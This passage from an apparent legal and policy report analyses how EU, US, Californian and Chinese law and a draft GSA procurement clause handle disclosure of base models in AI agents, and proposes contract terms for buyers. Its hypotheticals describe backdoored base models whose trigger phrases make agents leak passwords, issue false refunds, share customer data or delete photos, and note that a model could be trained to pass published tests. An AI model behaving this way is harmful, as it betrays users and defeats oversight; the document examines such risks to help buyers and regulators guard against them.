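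The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool or other component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, as amended in 2026, expressly includes suppliers of AI models. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the models are open-source.

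Such an agreement could cover the earlier models from which the base model was derived. The technical documentation for a high-risk system must explain how the provider used or modified other companies' pre-trained systems, and the provider may need the supplier's help to write that explanation. Regulators can demand this documentation, but the provider need not give it to customers, who instead receive instructions for use that must describe the system's limitations and foreseeable risks.

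It is hard to see how the rule would work for a downloaded model. An agent builder that downloads Qwen from Hugging Face signs no agreement with Alibaba, and open-source developers may refuse special terms, as BSA says they do for government contracts. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) says more generally that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles set out in the Act. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on Article 25 that could clarify what a builder should do when its supplier won't sign.

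Article 25 also covers a customer that changes what a system is for. If the furniture retailer used its shop agent to rank job applicants, the retailer would become the provider of a high-risk system. The agent builder would then have to tell the retailer about "known limitations and failure modes", which is the Act's most direct wording on hidden behaviour. For example, the builder would have to disclose that the agent revealed another customer's order in 2 of 30,000 test conversations. But the builder can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that its agent must not be turned into a high-risk system, and most builders of shop agents probably will.

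None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The regulation also added fines for breaking the Article 25 duties on cooperation and written agreements.

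### Security flaws in components

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software that customers install and any remote processing the software depends on, so it would cover Cursor's editor. It probably doesn't cover an agent that runs entirely on the builder's servers and that shoppers use through a web page.

From 11 December 2027, the maker of a covered product must check that components from other companies, including free ones, don't compromise its security. It must also keep a machine-readable list of at least the main components. The Act defines components broadly enough that downloaded weights should count, so the list would probably name the base model. Regulators can ask to see the list, but the maker doesn't have to show it to customers.

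Nobody has settled what a proper check of a base model involves. A maker can verify the model file's hash and scan the file for malicious code, but no existing method reliably finds a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. A court or regulator could reasonably expect the maker to run the best available tests and limit what the agent can do, without treating a missed backdoor as proof of carelessness.

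The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours, and it must also inform affected users. If thieves were using a secret phrase to make an installed agent send out passwords, the maker would have to report it. If the agent tended to paste in the wrong address by accident, the maker would have to report that under this duty only if somebody exploited it.

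Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, a high-risk AI system that meets the security requirements of the EU Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting those of the EU AI Act, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them.

### Liability for a defect nobody disclosed

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for certain harm from defects even if they were not negligent. Member states had to pass national laws to implement it by the same date.

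Suppose a family buys a home assistant agent in January 2027, and a backdoor in its base model makes it delete their photographs. The family can claim compensation from the agent builder, which can't avoid liability by blaming the base model it chose. Naming the model in advance would not remove that liability, because it comes from the defect. The family might also have a claim against the base model's developer as the maker of a defective component. But the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and whether a large company's free release counts as commercial could be disputed.

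If the family presents a plausible case, a court can order the builder to hand over relevant evidence, such as the record of which base model it used. If the builder refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, so even a secretive builder has a reason to keep good records.

The builder might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though some countries may not allow this defence. Where it is allowed, it could matter a great deal for backdoors, because a builder could cite the poor results of audits done without knowing the trigger. The defence would be weaker if the upstream developer had planted the backdoor itself, or if a published scan would have found it.

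The furniture retailer gets little from the directive, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data, with exceptions for things used for work. The directive does not cover money paid out in false refunds or the leak of a shopper's address by itself, though the shopper may have a claim for the leak under data protection law.

### The United States

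No general federal statute appears to require a company to name the base model in its product. If such a statute existed, officials would have had little reason to consider the disclosure plan of November 2026. Federal purchasing rules bind only companies that sell to the government.

Some federal law applies directly to models. According to the National Law Review, a January 2025 rule required export licenses worldwide for the weights of advanced closed models. The Commerce Department announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but never removed it from the federal code. The rule controls who may receive the weights, and a company can comply without telling its customers where the model came from.

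The Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices, is the main federal law that could apply to silence about a base model. The commission considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. A seller that says it trained a model from scratch when it started from Qwen has made a false claim, but one that doesn't mention its model's origin has probably not broken the law by silence alone.

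Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 falls between these two because it mentioned continued pretraining. A specialist would infer from the term that there was an earlier model, but most customers might not understand it. The commission would have to show that the omission left a misleading impression and that the base model's identity mattered to buyers. It might be easier to prove that it mattered to a company that handles defence contracts than to a student writing a game.

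The same law could cover hidden behaviour that the seller knows about. A builder would be making a deceptive claim if it advertised that an agent never shares customer data after seeing the agent share it in tests. The law would not help a customer whose builder had run no tests and made no promises. Customers also can't sue under the federal act themselves, although many state consumer laws allow private claims.

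Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required companies that make generative AI available to people in the state to publish documentation of its training data. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022. It also applies to companies that "substantially modify" such a system, which includes fine-tuning that materially changes its performance. This threshold is far lower than the Commission's one-third test, and the retailer's contractor or agent builder could well meet it.

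However, the law requires a company to disclose facts about its datasets, including their sources or owners, whether they contain personal information, and whether the company used synthetic data. The company only has to describe data it used itself, and the required facts do not include the parent model or the model that wrote the synthetic data. Cursor could describe its own coding data without mentioning Kimi. A builder that connected a downloaded model to tools without training it would have no data to describe.

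California's law on frontier models, SB 53, applies to few agent builders. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a company that modifies an earlier model must count the original training too. On the rough estimate above, Composer 2 used about an eighth of that threshold. The law also concerns catastrophic risks, and while a developer must publish facts about a new model such as its release date and intended uses, it does not have to disclose the model it was built from.

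### A public naming rule in China

China already has a rule of the kind that American officials were considering in November. Developers of generative AI services for the public have to register them with the authorities. In April 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that apps using a registered service must display the model's name and registration number, either prominently or on the product's information page.

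The rule lets the authorities trace an app to a model whose answers they have approved, which serves censorship as well as safety. It would also let researchers find the apps affected by a faulty model. But if a company fine-tunes a base model and registers the result under a new name, the public label may show only that name. The rule does not cover hidden behaviour, and it generally does not apply to services that a company uses only internally.

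### What falls between the laws

Suppose researchers announce the refund flaw in Alder-32B, and the retailer in Lisbon uses an Alder-based agent that runs on its builder's servers. The builder has not modified Alder enough to become a provider under the AI Act, the agent isn't high-risk, and a pure web service is probably outside the Cyber Resilience Act. If so, no EU law on AI or product security requires the builder to tell the retailer that the agent contains Alder.

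Data protection law would help the retailer learn who hosts the model, but not which base model the agent uses. The builder handles shoppers' personal data on the retailer's behalf, so it needs the retailer's authorisation before passing that data to subcontractors, such as a hosting company. Northlake would not be one of them, because it only published the weights and never receives the data. If the agent leaked a shopper's address, the builder would have to report the breach to the retailer, but could do so without naming the base model.

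A builder can also change the model without telling its customers. Article 53 requires upstream developers to keep their documentation for builders up to date, but the builder of an ordinary agent has no matching duty to its customers. If it replaced Alder, the retailer could unknowingly keep relying on tests of the old model.

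## What procurement clauses, supplier contracts and model licences require

The retailer in Lisbon has no clear legal right to the name of its agent's base model, so it has to get the name by contract. The US government faces the same problem with its suppliers, and its purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), spent the first half of 2026 drafting a clause to deal with it. Private buyers can borrow wording from the two published versions of the clause and avoid their gaps.

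### Two drafts of a federal clause

GSA circulated a first draft of the clause, numbered 552.239-7001, in January (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). A fuller draft followed on 6 March (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). GSA planned to add the clause to the next update of its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. When companies asked for more time to comment, GSA said it would consider the clause for the following update instead (GovWin, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*). On 17 June it published a heavily revised text and invited comments until 3 August.

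| Subject | Draft of 6 March | Revision of 17 June |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model will process government data, with exemptions for common commercial products and incidental uses |
| Naming the models | All AI systems used, within 30 days of award | All language models used or made available, and the companies in four supply-chain roles, by the contract's date or else 120 days after work starts |
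| Foreign models | Banned, along with foreign components | Contractors must make the most use they can of American-controlled models. Incidental foreign components are allowed |
| Suppliers | The contractor answers for their compliance | The contractor must choose and oversee them with due diligence, and pass duties down or get written confirmation |
| Incidents | Notice within 72 hours, including suspected incidents | Notice within 72 hours of any incident at a company handling government data, and of any known breach of the clause |
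| Changes | 30 days' notice of a planned change to the disclosed systems or suppliers | The same for any model or supplier, with immediate notice of emergency changes |
| Trade secrets | The government keeps confidential documents private | The contractor also need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets |

The clause still appears to be a draft, with no apparent step beyond the June text. GSA says in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) that it published that text to gather feedback before further action, such as formal rulemaking or a "deviation". A deviation lets an agency depart from the standard purchasing rules, so it could bring the clause into contracts sooner. GSA had labelled the March draft a deviation.

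### What the clause would reveal

The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), requires a contractor to "disclose all AI systems used in performance of this contract". The June text covers all models "used or made available", but its default disclosure deadline is so much later that an agency could use a system for about four months before learning which model was in it. By default, neither version requires the contractor to name the model before the agency awards the contract, when it could still choose another supplier.

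A list of models might also stop at the seller's own brand, such as Composer 2. The June text reduces this risk by requiring the contractor to disclose who fills each of four roles, which Crowell & Moring describes as follows:

- The developer designs, trains or makes available the foundational model.
- The system operator hosts and runs it.
- The system integrator selects it and adapts it to a particular use.
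- The service provider delivers the finished product to the customer.

In the furniture retailer's supply chain, Northlake would be the developer and the cloud company the operator. The contractor that fine-tuned the model would probably count as an integrator, and the agent builder as both integrator and service provider. Moonshot is arguably the developer of Composer 2's foundational model, so a list of roles might include Moonshot's name when a list of models would not. Cursor could reply that it is the developer because it trained the finished model.

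The two versions treat foreign models very differently. GSA's March version would have banned "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". That would have excluded French models as well as Chinese ones. It would also have excluded Composer 2, because Moonshot developed its base model.

In June, GSA replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of models that US-incorporated companies develop, manage and operate. To meet the criteria, a system's core model must not come from a company under the direction, influence or control of an adversary government, and the federal list of adversaries includes China. Open-source code and other incidental foreign components are acceptable if they bring no security risk or foreign control. Kimi would be hard to describe as incidental to Composer 2, but the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement says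 it can't tell how the rule applies to open-weight models with foreign contributors. Because the duty is only to "maximize" the use of American models, a contractor could also argue that none was good enough.

GSA asked the public whether the June text deals adequately with foreign control where "changes to the LLM could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions". So far, it has addressed the risk of hidden behaviour by looking at who controls the model. The March draft does not require anyone to search the weights for backdoors, and none of the June provisions that lawyers and trade associations discuss would add that requirement.

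Both versions would let the government request existing documents on a system's known biases and limitations. A contractor that had never tested for leaks would have nothing to hand over, as under Article 53 of the AI Act.

The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. The June text takes its definition of an incident from a general federal law on information security, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objects that the text doesn't define AI-specific incidents. A contractor would clearly have to report an agent that emailed a confidential file to a stranger, but it's less clear whether the contractor would have to report an unused backdoor that researchers had found in the base model.

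The trade-secret exception limits the duty to supply documents, so it probably wouldn't let a contractor withhold the model's name. But it would let the contractor withhold the weights, and comparing weights is the best way to check that the contractor named the right model. An agency that doubted the name would have to negotiate for access to the weights or rely on weaker tests of the product's answers.

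### The government website that used an Alibaba model

In September 2026, Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to let people search proposed federal regulations. Reuters later added, in a story carried by Hindustan Times, that the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology.

The case suggests, but doesn't prove, that agencies don't know their suppliers well. Somebody may have chosen the model knowingly, because it was cheap and the tool read only public documents, which left little to steal. A hidden tendency to leave certain regulations out of the results would be a worse danger, and few users would notice it.

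If a contractor built the search tool, the March draft would have banned the model and required the contractor to name it within 30 days of winning the contract. Under the June text, the model would probably fail the foreign-control criteria. But if the tool were a small part of a contract for a whole website, the contractor could claim the exemption for incidental uses and might never have to name the model.

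Neither version would apply if the agency's own staff had downloaded the model, because there would be no purchase to attach the clause to. To find such cases, an agency needs an inventory of every model it runs, including free ones.

### Terms a private buyer can ask for

The furniture retailer has far less bargaining power than GSA, but it also needs a shorter contract. Six terms would cover most of what it needs in a contract with the builder of the shop agent, which runs on the invented model Alder-32B.

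#### The base model and version

Before the retailer signs, the builder should state the base model's name, version, developer and host. If the builder downloaded the model, it should also give the hash of the files. The contract should define "base model" as the model that the builder or its supplier took from elsewhere, so that the builder can't answer with its own brand name. It should treat the statement as a promise, so that a false name is a breach even if the agent works perfectly.

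#### Notice before a change

Thirty days' notice, as in both federal drafts, would give the retailer time to repeat its tests. Both drafts also give the customer a period to use the old and new models side by side, which GSA set in March at 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The retailer could ask for the same and run its 30,000 test conversations on each model.

BSA rightly objects that a fixed waiting period could delay an urgent security fix. A builder also can't give a month's notice when a government cuts off a model overnight, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5. For emergencies, the contract could require same-day notice and let the retailer turn off automatic refunds until it has tested the replacement.

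BSA also suggests letting sellers give notice through ordinary release notes. That would suit customers whose staff read them, but an email would be better for a small shop. A builder that hosts downloaded weights has little reason to refuse advance notice, since it decides when to change them.

#### Known hidden behaviour

The retailer should ask for a contract term that is more precise than a list of "limitations". It would require the builder to report any case, in its own tests or its suppliers' reports, in which the agent disclosed data, used a tool without being asked to, or acted differently under an unexplained condition. The builder would also state how often each problem happened and what it had done in response. This duty should continue after signing, because some faults are found later.

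A promise to disclose everything "known" favours a builder that avoids finding out. BSA proposes a similar standard for federal contractors, who could rely on their suppliers' standard documents unless they had "actual knowledge" of a breach. Its list of acceptable documents includes SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls, and authorisation packages for government cloud services. These documents are useful evidence of how well a host protects its computers, but they give little information about behaviour stored in a model's weights. The retailer should therefore also ask which tests the builder ran, to find out whether it reported "none known" after looking for hidden behaviour or without looking.

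#### Audit access

Under both federal drafts, the government could run its own tests on the working system at any time and keep their content secret. BSA wants public benchmarks and advance notice instead, because companies can't design a product to pass a test they haven't seen. But secret tests are better for finding hidden behaviour, since a seller could train its model to pass a published test without removing that behaviour.

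A small retailer can't run a testing programme, but it could ask for a test copy of the agent that can't reach real orders or money. It could also reserve the right to appoint an outside auditor. To protect the builder's trade secrets, the auditor would inspect the finished weights under a confidentiality agreement and report only the findings.

#### Incident notice

The contract should count the discovery of a dangerous hidden behaviour as an incident, even if nobody has yet lost money. The 72-hour limit in the federal drafts is a reasonable starting point, but it may apply separately to each company in the chain. In the earlier example, thieves exploiting Alder-32B cost the retailer $4,000 a day. If the contractor learned of the flaw first and took three days to tell the builder, and the builder took another three to tell the retailer, the loss would reach $24,000. A single 72-hour limit,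 starting when either company first discovers the flaw, would halve that loss.

BSA wants the time limit for notifying customers to start only once a company has confirmed an incident. This would spare customers many false alarms, but a slow investigation could delay the warning indefinitely. The retailer could ask for a short provisional notice whenever the suspected fault involves payments or personal data, because it would lose little by turning off automatic refunds for a day.

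#### Indemnity

An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses, so the builder can give one without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

The limit on how much the seller must pay matters as much as its promise to pay. Software sellers commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. If the retailer pays $1,000 a month, such a limit would cover $12,000 of a $40,000 loss. The retailer could ask for a higher limit for unauthorised payments and leaked data, the losses it fears most.

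The federal drafts are little help here. Their specific remedy requires the contractor to pay the cost of shutting a system down if the government ends the contract over the clause's rules on truthfulness and political neutrality. The June text caps this payment at a percentage of the contract's value but leaves the percentage blank.

### Where the chain of contracts breaks

If the builder accepts all six terms, it can demand the same promises from its contractor and its host, because it pays them. But Northlake only published the weights of Alder-32B under a licence, and may not know that the builder exists.

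Common open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, supply the work "as is", with no promise that it is free of faults. They give the builder no right to a warning, a correction or compensation. So if Northlake's training left a backdoor in the model, the builder alone is responsible under the contracts, unless the contractor agreed to share that responsibility.

GSA's drafts show how hard it is to close this gap by contract. Under the June text, a contractor may show due diligence by passing the clause's duties down to its suppliers or by getting written confirmation that they comply. An open-weight developer has no reason to accept those duties or confirm compliance, and BSA adds that some of these developers may no longer be "active and contactable". Because the contractor "may" use these two methods, it could argue that its own tests of the model should also count. Until GSA confirms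 that, a contractor using an open-weight model would be taking a legal risk.

Developers of closed models create a similar problem when they refuse to change their standard terms. The law firm Jones Walker thinks the revision does not solve this problem. GSA would give its clause priority over a contractor's commercial terms, but that priority applies only to companies that have agreed to the clause. The clause can make a contractor liable for a promise without giving the contractor a way to get the same promise from the developer.

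Federal law may widen the gap. BSA cites a provision of the defence authorisation act for 2026 that will limit which clauses the Pentagon can require in subcontracts for commercial products. It binds the Pentagon but not GSA, and takes effect only when the Pentagon publishes a list of permitted clauses. But Pentagon offices often buy through GSA's contracts. If BSA reads the law correctly, a contractor might have to pass the duties down to subcontractors when a civilian agency places an order, but not when the Pentagon orders the same product.

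BSA also quotes three senators who complained that the clause makes contractors liable for suppliers with no direct link to the government. They wrote on 11 June, six days before GSA published the revision. Their complaint best fits the March draft, which made the contractor fully responsible for every provider's compliance. The June version requires only due diligence, though the contractor must still find a way to demonstrate it.

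A builder can narrow the gap by renting Alder-32B from a host that will sign a contract. The host can promise to run the unaltered version 2.1, keep no customer data and report intrusions. The host can't vouch for the text Northlake used to train the model, and would probably charge a great deal to insure against a backdoor that nobody knows how to rule out.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argues that a contractor should pay shutdown costs only if the fault is connected to something it did or failed to do. That principle is reasonable, but many of a builder's decisions can contribute to a loss. The builder chose Alder-32B, connected the refund tool and decided how much the agent could pay without approval. The retailer did none of this, unless it asked for a higher limit. A fair contract might make the builder pay in full for any remaining loss that sensible limits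 would have prevented, and split the rest between the two.

Even a generous indemnity protects the retailer only if the builder can pay it. A backdoor in a base model can affect all of a builder's customers in the same week. If 200 retailers each lose $40,000, the builder owes $8 million but collects only $2.4 million a year in fees from them. The retailer should therefore ask whether the builder's insurance covers such an event, and keep its own limit on refunds regardless of the contract's terms. Smaller builders will find these terms hardest to meet. PSC warns that the cost of complying with GSA's clause could also fall disproportionately on small businesses.

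### Credit in model licences

The licence is often the only legal link between an agent builder and the developer of an open-weight model. It gives the builder no warranty and imposes duties that usually include crediting the developer.

Under the MIT licence, anyone who passes on a copy of the work must keep the developer's copyright notice with it. Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they have changed. These duties apply to copies, so the builder must include the notice if it gives the retailer the model's files. If the agent runs on the builder's servers, the retailer receives no copy, and the builder doesn't have to show customers the notice.

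Some developers require more visible credit. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires a company that offers a product containing the model to display "Built with Llama" prominently, for instance on a website or in the product's documentation. A customer could learn from this that the product uses a Llama model, but not which version it is or what the builder changed.

Such terms exist to give the developer credit, and normally only the developer can enforce them. If the builder leaves out the required words, the retailer can't sue for breach because it isn't party to the licence. The developer can also waive the duty for a company without asking that company's customers.

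Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Moonshot's licence required Cursor to display the name of Kimi K2.5, the model it used. The duty applies only to products above a threshold for users or revenue, and press reports disagree on the thresholds. A professional tool earns a lot from each user, so it could pass the revenue threshold long before the user threshold.

Even a company that crosses a threshold may not have to give the credit, because Moonshot can agree different terms with any company. The terms of its partnership with Cursor don't appear to be public, and Moonshot may have waived the credit or left the ordinary licence in force. Moonshot's congratulations suggest that it had no serious complaint once Cursor had named Kimi, but they don't show whether Cursor had met the licence's terms on launch day. If Moonshot had waived the credit, Cursor could have complied with its licence without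 telling customers which base model it used.
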